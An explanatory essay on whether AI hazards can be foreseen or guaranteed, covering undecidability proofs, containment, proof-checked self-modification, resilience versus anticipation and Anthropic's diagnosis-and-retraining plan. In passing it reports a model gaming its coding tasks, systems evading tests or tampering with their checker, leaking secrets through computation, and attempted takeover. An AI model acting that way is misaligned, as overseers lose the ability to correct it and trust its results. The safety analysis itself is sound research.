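# Predicting the hazards of an intelligent system, and whether diagnosing its mind can replace a guarantee

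## The question: foreseeing harm or diagnosing faults

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it takes the same approach as bridge and aircraft engineering, where engineers work out in advance how a system could do damage, then build or steer it so that it does not. The strongest outcome of this approach is a guarantee, which is a proof that a stated property holds in every situation the stated assumptions cover. But developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and nobody can tell from inspecting a trained system what it will do in every situation. Several mathematical results also show that some kinds of prediction are impossible or require too much computation to be practical. One response is to give up on guarantees and treat the system as a doctor treats a patient, by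 studying how the artificial mind works, looking for signs of a fault, finding the cause and treating it.

### The argument in five steps

Call a state or action of a system a *hazard* if serious harm follows from it. The case for moving from guarantees to diagnosis then goes like this:

1. To control an intelligent system, people must keep it away from hazards.
2. To keep it away from hazards, they must predict in time whether it will reach one.
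3. Nobody can compute that prediction, or the computation costs too much.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the system is safe.
5. So understanding the system's mind, and diagnosing and correcting its faults, must do the work instead.

Step 1 is nearly a definition. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, defines control as the ability to influence another system towards the states one wants. It adds that control in this sense is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

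Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the fullest defence of step 2, in an essay for a contest on the future of AI run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They hold that predicting what an AI system will do is a more basic problem than giving it the right goals. The natural objection is that one can trust a system without foreseeing its behaviour. Nobody needs to know the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to know that the move will bring it closer to winning, because knowing its goal is enough.

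They reply that with a trained system, nobody knows the goal independently of the behaviour. If "goal" is a summary of what the system tends to do, citing it is circular. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, it may not be the one its makers intended. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth may have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting floors red once it has access to paint. Nobody knows how to wire a suitable goal into a general system by hand, either.

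This argument works against trusting a system's goals, but it is much weaker against simply restricting what the system can do. A zookeeper can lock up a tiger without knowing what it plans to do, as long as he knows roughly how strong tigers are. "Predict" in step 2 can mean anything from naming the system's exact next action to knowing one thing it will never be able to do, and step 3 is far more plausible if "predict" means naming exact actions.

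Step 4 follows only if step 3 is true of the particular system somebody wants to run. Step 5 is weak because it argues by elimination, and the failure of guarantees is no evidence that diagnosis succeeds. Diagnosis also involves some prediction, since a developer who repairs a fault and releases the system again is predicting that the fault will not come back. If no kind of foresight were possible, the developer would have no reason to expect the repair to last.

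### A system as states and transitions

We can describe step 3 with a simple model. A system has a set of possible states and a transition rule *f*, which gives the next state from the present one. Starting from a state s₀, the system moves to s₁ = f(s₀), then to s₂ = f(s₁), and so on. If the outside world affects the system, the rule also takes an input at each step. Some states are hazards. The *prediction problem* is to decide, before running the system, whether it will reach a hazard. The *horizon* is the number of steps the answer has to cover.

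Now suppose the machine has n parts, each either on or off. A state is a complete list of which parts are on. Two parts give four states, three give eight, and n parts give 2ⁿ. A tiny machine with 300 parts, equivalent to less than 40 bytes of memory, has 2³⁰⁰ states. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

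Checking the states one by one is hopeless, but a proof can sometimes rule out a hazard without doing so. Suppose all 300 parts start switched off, every step flips exactly two of them, and the hazard is any state with exactly one part on. Each step either changes the number of parts that are on by two or leaves it unchanged. That number starts at zero, so it is always even, and the machine can never reach the hazard. A property like this evenness, which holds at every step whatever path the run takes, is an *invariant*. If someone can find an invariant that excludes the hazard, they can rule it out no matter how many states the system has.

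### Undecidable, NP-complete, PSPACE-hard

Some machines have no convenient invariant. Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to predict what such machines will do, and the difficulty depends heavily on what exactly one wants to know.

| What one wants to know about the machine | How hard it is in general |
|---|---|
| Does it reach a hazard within T steps, from a known start and with known inputs? | Easy for small T: simulate T steps |
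| Is there any series of inputs that brings it to a hazard within a short horizon? | NP-complete |
| Does it ever reach a hazard, with n parts and no limit on the horizon? | PSPACE-hard |
| Does it ever reach a hazard, if its memory can grow without limit? | Undecidable |

A type of question is *undecidable* if no single program can answer yes or no correctly in every instance. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. A 2021 proof that no program can check every program for harm builds on it. Undecidability requires unlimited memory. A machine with finitely many states that runs without outside input must eventually repeat a state and then loop, so in principle one could predict all its behavior by simulating it until the first repetition. But with 300 two-state parts, the first repetition may be 2³⁰⁰ steps away,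 which is far too many to simulate.

*NP-complete* problems are solvable, and a yes answer is quick to check once somebody supplies the evidence. If a series of inputs drives the machine into a hazard, anyone can feed in the series and watch, but finding it may mean searching through an enormous number of candidates. "Complete" means that every problem with quickly checkable evidence translates into an NP-complete one, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. One bad input is enough to prove that a system is dangerous, but a guarantee claims that no bad input exists, and there is no known form of short evidence that can prove this in general.

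*PSPACE-hard* problems are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with no limit on time, using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For these problems, even a yes answer may lack short evidence, because the path to the hazard can be extremely long.

All three terms describe the worst case over a whole class of problems, so a given instance may still be easy. The machine that flips two parts at a time belongs to a PSPACE-hard class, but a simple observation about even numbers was enough to solve it. Engineers routinely solve NP-complete problems with very large numbers of variables when the instances have helpful structure. For undecidability, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of pocket calculators. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, but people build reliable calculators anyway. Nobody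 expects a calculator to run arbitrary programs, whereas a general intelligence presumably could, so they think its developers have to show that their system is predictable.

They also try to extend step 3 from classes to particular systems. They argue that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated. But a program that predicted the system's safety would have to be simpler than the system, and a sufficiently intelligent system could then run that program on itself and learn the result early. They conclude that no such program can exist. They offer the premise about deliberation as an intuition, without a proof, and it seems too weak to support this conclusion. A system can know for certain that it will never do something, without knowing what it will decide, if none of its possible decisions would lead it to do that thing. At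 most, the argument rules out certainty about hazards that depend on what the system decides.

It also doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, as they concede, since a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. They argue against probabilistic prediction using the good regulator theorem from 1970, which they take to mean that whatever controls a system must match it in structure and so be about as complex and as risky. Brcic and Yampolskiy read that theorem more narrowly. It concerns optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

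The claim that nobody can foresee the harm is therefore incomplete without saying which property is being predicted, over which inputs and time horizon, and how much work the prediction takes. The property matters because predicting a system's exact next action is very different from predicting that it won't cause one particular disaster. The inputs matter too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Epic's sepsis-detection tool, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, where the patients were not the ones used in the validation. The amount of work matters because a method that works for 300 parts may be useless for 300 billion.

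### Anticipation and resilience

The choice between foreseeing trouble and dealing with it once it appears is older than AI safety. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for handling the risks of technology. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, as when a government forbids the sale of a drug. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation*, 2007).

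Wildavsky thought resilience was usually a better strategy than anticipation, mainly because anticipation requires so much knowledge. An article credited to him and Adam Wildavsky on Econlib, an online economics library, lists what people would have to know: what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedies work without making things worse. Resilience requires far less foresight, but it needs a large stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can apply to unexpected problems. Within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky had already objected to the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, in a letter to *American Scientist* titled *Trial Without Error* (1979). He wrote that people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can do nothing new.

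He did not want to drop anticipation, though. The same letter describes a balance between guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and relying on the ability to respond to the rest. A version of this view is current in AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They mean the resilience of a whole society, which is broader than repairing a single model.

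The standard objection is that resilience is useless if the first harm cannot be undone. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which there is no return to the states one wants, so nobody can recover from it or learn from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, raises the objection about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had built to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix it on Mars. In November 1982, after the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one that would have repaired the damage, and NASA never regained contact. Because the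 means of correcting a system is part of that system, a fault can disable it too.

How far this applies to AI is disputed. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, grants that there may be a first moment at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and that nobody would learn anything from a failure at that moment. But he argues that people can learn from smaller failures before then, for instance by catching a system trying to take over. He adds that people have sometimes got hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where less was at stake. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems teach something but denies that they teach enough. He argues that an experiment everyone is sure to survive lacks the danger of the real situation, so it is a poor test, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust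 them with a billion.

They disagree about how much carries over from safe tests to dangerous conditions, and neither has a way to measure it. The objection doesn't strengthen the case for anticipation either, because irreversible harm makes foresight more valuable but no easier to get. Yudkowsky's other space probe example, the Mars Observer, failed three days before it was due to enter orbit, although NASA knew the relevant physics and had years to prepare. He also says that mathematics cannot prove AI safe, even in principle.

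### What diagnosis has to deliver

Diagnosis does not fit neatly on either side of Wildavsky's contrast between anticipation and resilience. Resilience means responding after damage has occurred. A developer who diagnoses a model hopes to act earlier, after a fault becomes visible but before it hurts anyone, which is possible only if there is an interval between the two.

Some researchers take the medical comparison literally and describe AI failures as mental disorders. *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also proposes diagnosing and correcting faults, but without the psychiatric terms. It aims to correct *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers or users did not intend. Developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and audit it along the way with many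 methods at once. If they see a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model and look for the cause of any new warning sign. Anthropic acknowledges that this largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. Without them, the plan depends on four things going right.

Diagnosis can prevent harm only if it reveals the fault first. Anthropic assumes that some known technique could do this for an early human-level system misaligned enough to do unrecoverable damage. It proposes using about six techniques together, on the theory that no model of that level could evade all of them at once. That theory depends on how independent the techniques are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the premise that every alignment technique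 may well fail under some conditions. If the same conditions defeat all six, using them together is not much better than using one.

Diagnosis also requires finding the right cause. Anthropic wants to treat the cause of a misalignment and not just mask its first symptoms, yet it settles for a quick and approximate identification of that cause. A developer who gets the cause wrong may still make the symptom disappear, and an outside observer could mistake this for fixing the misalignment.

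The correction also has to hold in situations that nobody tested. Every round of testing and retraining favours models that pass the tests, and a model can pass because it is sound or because the tests miss its faults. Anthropic thinks that a developer with excellent and varied tests might repeat this process thousands of times without spoiling them, but that with only two or three tests, a few rounds could be enough to spoil them. In an early example, Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found the model gaming its coding tasks. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

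The plan also depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers free to take as long as the repair needs, since each retry may throw away a large part of an expensive training run. Anthropic limits the plan to systems at roughly the level of human experts. With systems that reason much better than people, it expects repairs to be harder and tests easier to evade.

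## The 2021 proof that no program can check every program for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that is the best-known argument that nobody can compute whether a system will reach a hazard. It treats a superintelligence as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. To contain R, people would let it run only after a second program, Harm(R, D), had returned "no harm". The proof assumes that they have a precise definition of harm and a complete description of R and D, and that Harm may take as long as it needs, as long as it eventually stops. Even then, nobody can write a version of Harm that gives the right answer for every program and every input.

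### The halting problem

The impossibility comes from the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Suppose somebody had written a program H that could tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. They could then use H to write another program, G, which takes the text of any program p and works like this:

1. G runs H to find out whether p would stop if p received its own text as input.
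2. If H returns "stops", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs forever", G stops.

When G is given its own text, it runs forever if H returns "stops" and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

Watching a program run can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever, because a program that hasn't stopped after a billion steps may still stop at the next one.

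### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues take any program T and any input I and build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an operation that harms people. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it can do no harm itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops and never does otherwise. Anyone with a perfect harm-checking program, Harm, could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so a perfect Harm cannot exist.

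Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026. In his example, a program checks the even numbers in order and opens a safe if it finds an exception. The program is harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false. A checker that correctly judged every program would therefore have to settle the conjecture and every other problem that someone could build into a program this way.

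The proof is a close relative of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. To prove this, pick a program q that has the property, and build a program that first runs T on I and then behaves exactly like q. If T stops, the new program has the property. If T never stops, the new program never gives any output. Suppose that a program without any output lacks the property. Then anyone who could decide the property could decide whether T stops. (If a program without output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

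Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any property that some machines have and others lack. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that it doesn't cover how fast a machine runs or how it is built, such as its number of states, which anyone can count. This undermines a second claim in the 2021 paper, that people may be unable to recognise a superintelligence when it arrives. Intelligence probably depends on speed as well as output, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether people can recognise a superintelligence.

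Fox extends the criticism to containment, because a machine could leak secrets through the way it computes, for example by briefly writing them into memory that somebody else can read. The criticism doesn't affect the main proof, which uses HaltHarm to reduce the halting problem directly to the harm problem, without Rice's theorem. Fox also proves that a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable.

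### From all programs to one superintelligence

So far the proof is about the class of all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that its possible inputs include every program with every input, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

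The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, disputed this step within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem about arbitrary programs but notes that engineers study particular programs, which they have chosen and can restrict. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is completely predictable. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. On the added assumption, CSER argues that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing the programs they follow.

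The reply is right about the theorem, but the contrast between arbitrary and particular programs needs refining, because the question can be undecidable even for one particular program. An interpreter, which reads the text of other programs and runs them, is a particular program, and engineers may understand every line of it. But if it runs whatever text it receives, and that text can trigger the harmful operation, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the interpreter will do harm. The undecidability in this case comes from the inputs. Safety therefore depends on whether arbitrary input can be run as code with access to something dangerous.

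This also shows that the added assumption is too weak for its purpose. A system can simulate every program without giving any of them access to a harmful operation. The 2021 proof depends on this kind of separation, because T has to run in isolation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, but say it works only for highly restricted programs. They argue that a superintelligence that is to help with epidemics or climate change must use a language in which one can write any program, and must take in the state of the world. The need for such a language proves little, since one can write the "I am not dangerous" program in it too. The need to take in the state of the world is a more serious objection, because an AI agent that reads web pages and writes and runs its own code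 is fairly close to the interpreter in the example. Its developers could avoid the problem by restricting what the code can reach, but this would make the agent less useful, and neither side has measured by how much.

The proof still shows that no program can check every program for harm. If developers let a system run any code it comes across, with access to dangerous operations, no method will always correctly predict what will happen. It might still be possible to prove that a particular superintelligence is safe. CSER claims only that theory does not rule out prediction. It accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

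The 2021 paper is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. It concedes that people who relax the problem may get by with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", a passage missing from the first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Much of that caution is missing from later writing. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, treats the proof as showing that complete containment is impossible. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. This again turns a limit on what one method can do for all systems into a claim about each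 system.

### A checker that may answer "unknown"

The 2021 proof applies only to a checker that always answers yes or no. A real checker can also answer "unknown", and its operators can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. The checker approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and it answers "unknown" if a fixed search time runs out. Such a checker need never be wrong, but its operators will turn away some harmless programs.

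Pérez-Acle works out the limits of this approach for an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code which ones may run. The gatekeeper's rulebook requires every approval to have evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If programs must never open a safe, watching them run will eventually expose every violation, but no rulebook can approve all the programs that obey this rule without also approving one that breaks it.

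He also shows that every sound rulebook of n bits misses a harmless program of about n bits. Take a program that searches for evidence, under the rulebook, that it is itself harmless, and opens the safe if it finds any. Finding evidence would make the program harmful, and a sound rulebook never approves a harmful program, so the search can't succeed. The program therefore searches forever without opening the safe. It is harmless, but the rulebook can never approve it. The program needs to contain little more than the rulebook itself, so it is also about n bits long.

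A gatekeeper can reject this program without losing anything, because nobody needs it. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, as well as self-referential programs like this one, and found that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. But small random programs are a poor model of an AI system's code, so we can't infer from the simulation how often a real checker would have to answer "unknown". That rate matters because a checker that always answers "unknown" is never wrong but is useless.

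Some rules are harder to check than a ban. A program might have to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received. If the report for one memo pauses while the report for the other continues, an observer can't tell whether the first is finished or just slow, and so can never be certain of some leaks. Or a program might have to answer every customer eventually. A customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and however many customers the program has answered, there is always another. Pérez-Acle proves that for both rules, no procedure can confirm all the programs that break the rule or all those that follow it. This matters for AI because some hazards are failures to act, which may never produce an event that an observer could catch.

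### A finite horizon

If the input is known and the check covers only the first T steps, the problem becomes decidable, because the checker can simulate the run. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right needs nearly T steps for at least some programs, about as many as running them takes. If a checker always finished much earlier, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and uses the remaining steps to do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

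This may be practical for a single known input, because developers can run the program in isolation first. It doesn't help much with a system that will receive unforeseen inputs, because the check covers only simulated inputs.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of proof, but replace the harmful operation with a change of goal. Their system simulates T and switches to another goal if T stops. No algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether it will keep its goal forever. They conclude that people have to check systems while the systems are running, and they calculate how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier units were correct. Then a stretch of L units is entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. To guarantee that this probability is at least τ, checks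 can be at most ln τ / ln p units apart, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that gives 13 units.

The calculation is sound, but it doesn't depend on the undecidability result. Developers could have good reasons to run regular checks even if they could decide every question about halting, and a developer with a proof for one system might need fewer checks. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value of p. A check after an irreversible action is too late, so Li and colleagues also want checks before such actions.

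### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to remove the problem by building AI systems only from parts that always finish, so that the whole system always finishes. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), uses ordinary neural networks as an example. A network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a program that can judge whether an output is acceptable for an input could in principle check the network's output for every one.

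The check that Melo and colleagues describe is possible because the programs always halt and their inputs have a fixed length. Halting alone would not be enough. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and output a harmful command if T has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it gives a harmful output for some n if and only if T eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs are safe.

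With that restriction the problem is decidable, but a text of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call for systems with about 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and with few enough final states, perhaps 32, for a group of specialists to analyse each one. General-purpose AI systems have far more of both.

Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as it appears, which requires no prediction. If the judge rejects the output, the system emits a harmless substitute. Every output that leaves the system has then passed the judge, whatever the network does internally, and this is an invariant in the sense of the previous section. The method works well for simple requirements. For example, if a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, a final step can force the number to lie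 between 0 and 1.

Checking for harm in the real world depends on the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already written. They say that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. Judging whether an email or a piece of code will hurt someone may require predicting what happens after it leaves the system, which was the original problem. When developers let a language model act repeatedly as an agent, a judge that evaluates one output at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence, and the whole system may no longer halt. Melo and colleagues would restore halting with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question decidable again, but they point out that the answer may still be that the system is harmful.

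### Systems that modify themselves

A safety certificate applies to the system as checked, but an AI system might later rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell in advance whether certified safety will survive such a change. He grants that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite system, although the search may take far too much computation. He objects to Melo and colleagues that no single algorithm can do this for every finite system. A developer who runs one fixed system doesn't need such an algorithm, so the objection matters only if the system can turn into others.

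Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the text of any program x into the text of its next version, Φ(x). His theorem says that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the change preserves the program's status, meaning that x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under Φ. He derives the corollary that even if x is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

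The corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The rule Φ replaces each program with a new one that answers no input except possibly 0, so the next version is always unsafe. If x is known to be safe, an algorithm that always prints "the next version will be unsafe" is right every time. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because nobody can tell in general whether x was safe, which the corollary assumes is already known.

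The claim is true for other rules. Let x be a harmless program that prints the text of some program T, and let Φ turn x into a program that runs T and then does harm. Even if we know that x is safe, no algorithm can decide for every T whether the next version is safe. So some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable in the way Gumbau Mezquita describes, but this is no reason to think that all are.

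Developers could also allow a modification only if it comes with a formal proof that the new version is safe, and have a fixed program check the proof, rather than accept every modification and then predict its effects. If the first version is safe and every later version must pass this check, then every version is safe, however many changes there are and whatever they are. The system can then keep changing its behaviour under a lasting guarantee of safety, which the corollary was meant to rule out.

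Gumbau Mezquita correctly notes a drawback of this method, that the system must forgo safe changes whose proofs are too complex. He adds that the repeated checks have no general guarantee of correctness, which seems to confuse finding a proof with checking one. Nobody can guarantee that a proof will be found for every safe change, but if the checker works and the logical theory behind it is sound, a proof that passes the check is correct.

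The same point answers two of his other arguments. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a short program can do it for a far more capable system. He also argues that a verifier can inspect only finitely many inputs, so a system could behave well on those and badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to proofs, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, one line of algebra shows that its output is always even.

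The proof requirement creates a problem if the system may also replace the checker. Haider describes an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good, and that tries to build a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. The AI therefore can't prove that everything its successor proves in the same formal system is true, so it has no proof that the successor's actions will be good. Developers can avoid this by keeping the checker outside the part of the system that changes and judging for themselves whether to trust the checker's logic. They then depend on the system being unable to tamper with the checker and on a written definition of safety that covers the harms they care about. They also need a person or an AI to produce proofs about very large neural networks, which is a separate problem.

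### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) tries to derive a limit on verification from the amount of information in a case. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, since there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to write them out. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits but 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so for every length, some strings cannot be produced by a program shorter than themselves.

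In Hasan's model, x encodes a single case: an input to an AI system, the system's output, and a policy that the output should satisfy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. He proves that in any sound formal theory whose proofs a program can list, there is a limit beyond which no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the theory proves such a statement for a very large n.
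2. Write a program that goes through all the proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form with this n, and then prints the x in it.
3. This program needs a fixed number of bits for the search, plus about log n bits to specify n. For large n, that is far less than n.
4. So a program much shorter than n prints x, although the theory has proved that no program of n bits or fewer does. The theory is sound, so this is a contradiction.

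The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on P. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove "K(x) > n" for large n, and a theory that can't prove one half of a conjunction can't prove the whole.

Hasan's corollary, by contrast, is that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity. But to certify a case, a verifier has to prove only P(x), not that the case is complex. Suppose x complies if its last bit is 0. Half of all strings then comply, which more than satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of these strings have very high complexity. A verifier can certify every one of them by looking at the last bit. More realistic policies can be just as easy to check. A program can confirm that a car kept its minimum stopping distance in one recorded situation by comparing a few numbers, however irregular the rest of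 the recording is.

The corollary's conclusion is true for some policies, such as a requirement that a program in the output never open the safe. But it is true because of the halting problem, regardless of how complex the case is.

Hasan's remedy conflicts with the corollary. He recommends that an AI system attach to each output a proof that it complies with the policy. If the corollary were true, the theory would contain no proof for some compliant cases. Where a proof exists, a fixed verifier could eventually find it without help by going through all possible proofs in order. Attaching the proof is still useful because it saves the verifier a search that could be hopelessly long, but that benefit concerns the amount of computation, which Hasan says his result does not depend on.

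## A chess program whose moves cannot be foreseen

A system may be better at its task than the people trying to predict it, which is a simpler reason to doubt foresight than undecidability. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* why its programmers could not have known its moves in advance. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to enter a move for each, and a program that only repeated its programmers' choices would have played no better than they did. The programmers had to give up predicting Deep Blue's moves to build a player stronger than themselves.

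They still had good reason to expect it to steer games towards a win, and they could have proved that it would never make an illegal move. A chess program can work by listing the legal moves in a position, estimating how good each one is, and playing the one it rates highest. If the list is correct, the chosen move is legal however the estimating works, so the proof doesn't need to cover the estimating, which is the part that makes the program strong.

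### Path, outcome and invariant

In this example, "predict" can mean three things. Predicting a *path* means naming the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that the system will pass through. Predicting an *outcome* means naming the kind of state the run will end in, such as a position where Black is checkmated. Proving an *invariant* means showing that a property holds in every possible run, as the argument about even numbers did for the 300-part machine. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict the path, but they could expect the outcome and prove the invariant.

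People can also prove the outcome in a small enough part of chess. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2018) studies the ending in which White has a king and a rook against a lone king. Its strategy for White is to mate quickly if possible, and otherwise mostly to shrink the rectangle of squares open to the black king. Black may reply with any legal move, so nobody can predict the course of a game. But the paper proves that White plays only legal moves, never loses the rook, and mates within 33 moves from any of the 175,168 possible starting positions.

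One of their methods works backwards from checkmate. A program collects the positions in which the strategy mates at once, then repeatedly adds every position where, after White's move, all of Black's replies lead into the collection. When there is nothing left to add, the strategy always wins if the collection contains every starting position. The check took about five seconds and exposed bugs in the first version of their code. They also proved the result from general lemmas, which cover looser versions of the strategy that leave White a choice of moves. Someone who can't predict White's choice can therefore still know that White will win.

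Proving outcomes this way soon becomes impractical. Tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces take about 140 terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. Proving legality remains practical because it doesn't require examining whole games. Deep Blue's victory was expected but not proven, and the match was close, with *Chess and Informatics* giving the score as 3.5 to 2.5.

A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, shows that this expectation does not come from adding up guesses about individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about the next move of either program, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unlikely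 move by Deep Blue is probably strong in a way its opponent has missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Beyond the probabilities, the observer knows that Deep Blue selects moves that lead to winning.

Sometimes the weaker player even predicts the outcome better. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. People can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates White as winning until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule.

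### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalizes the Deep Blue example into a proof. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions, even if they know its ultimate goals.

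The proof is about what people can predict in their heads. Someone who runs a copy of Deep Blue on a second computer can predict its moves without becoming any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid", and to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader comments there that one could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. A copy is less useful for predicting an AI system that acts in the world, because it predicts the original only if it receives the same inputs.

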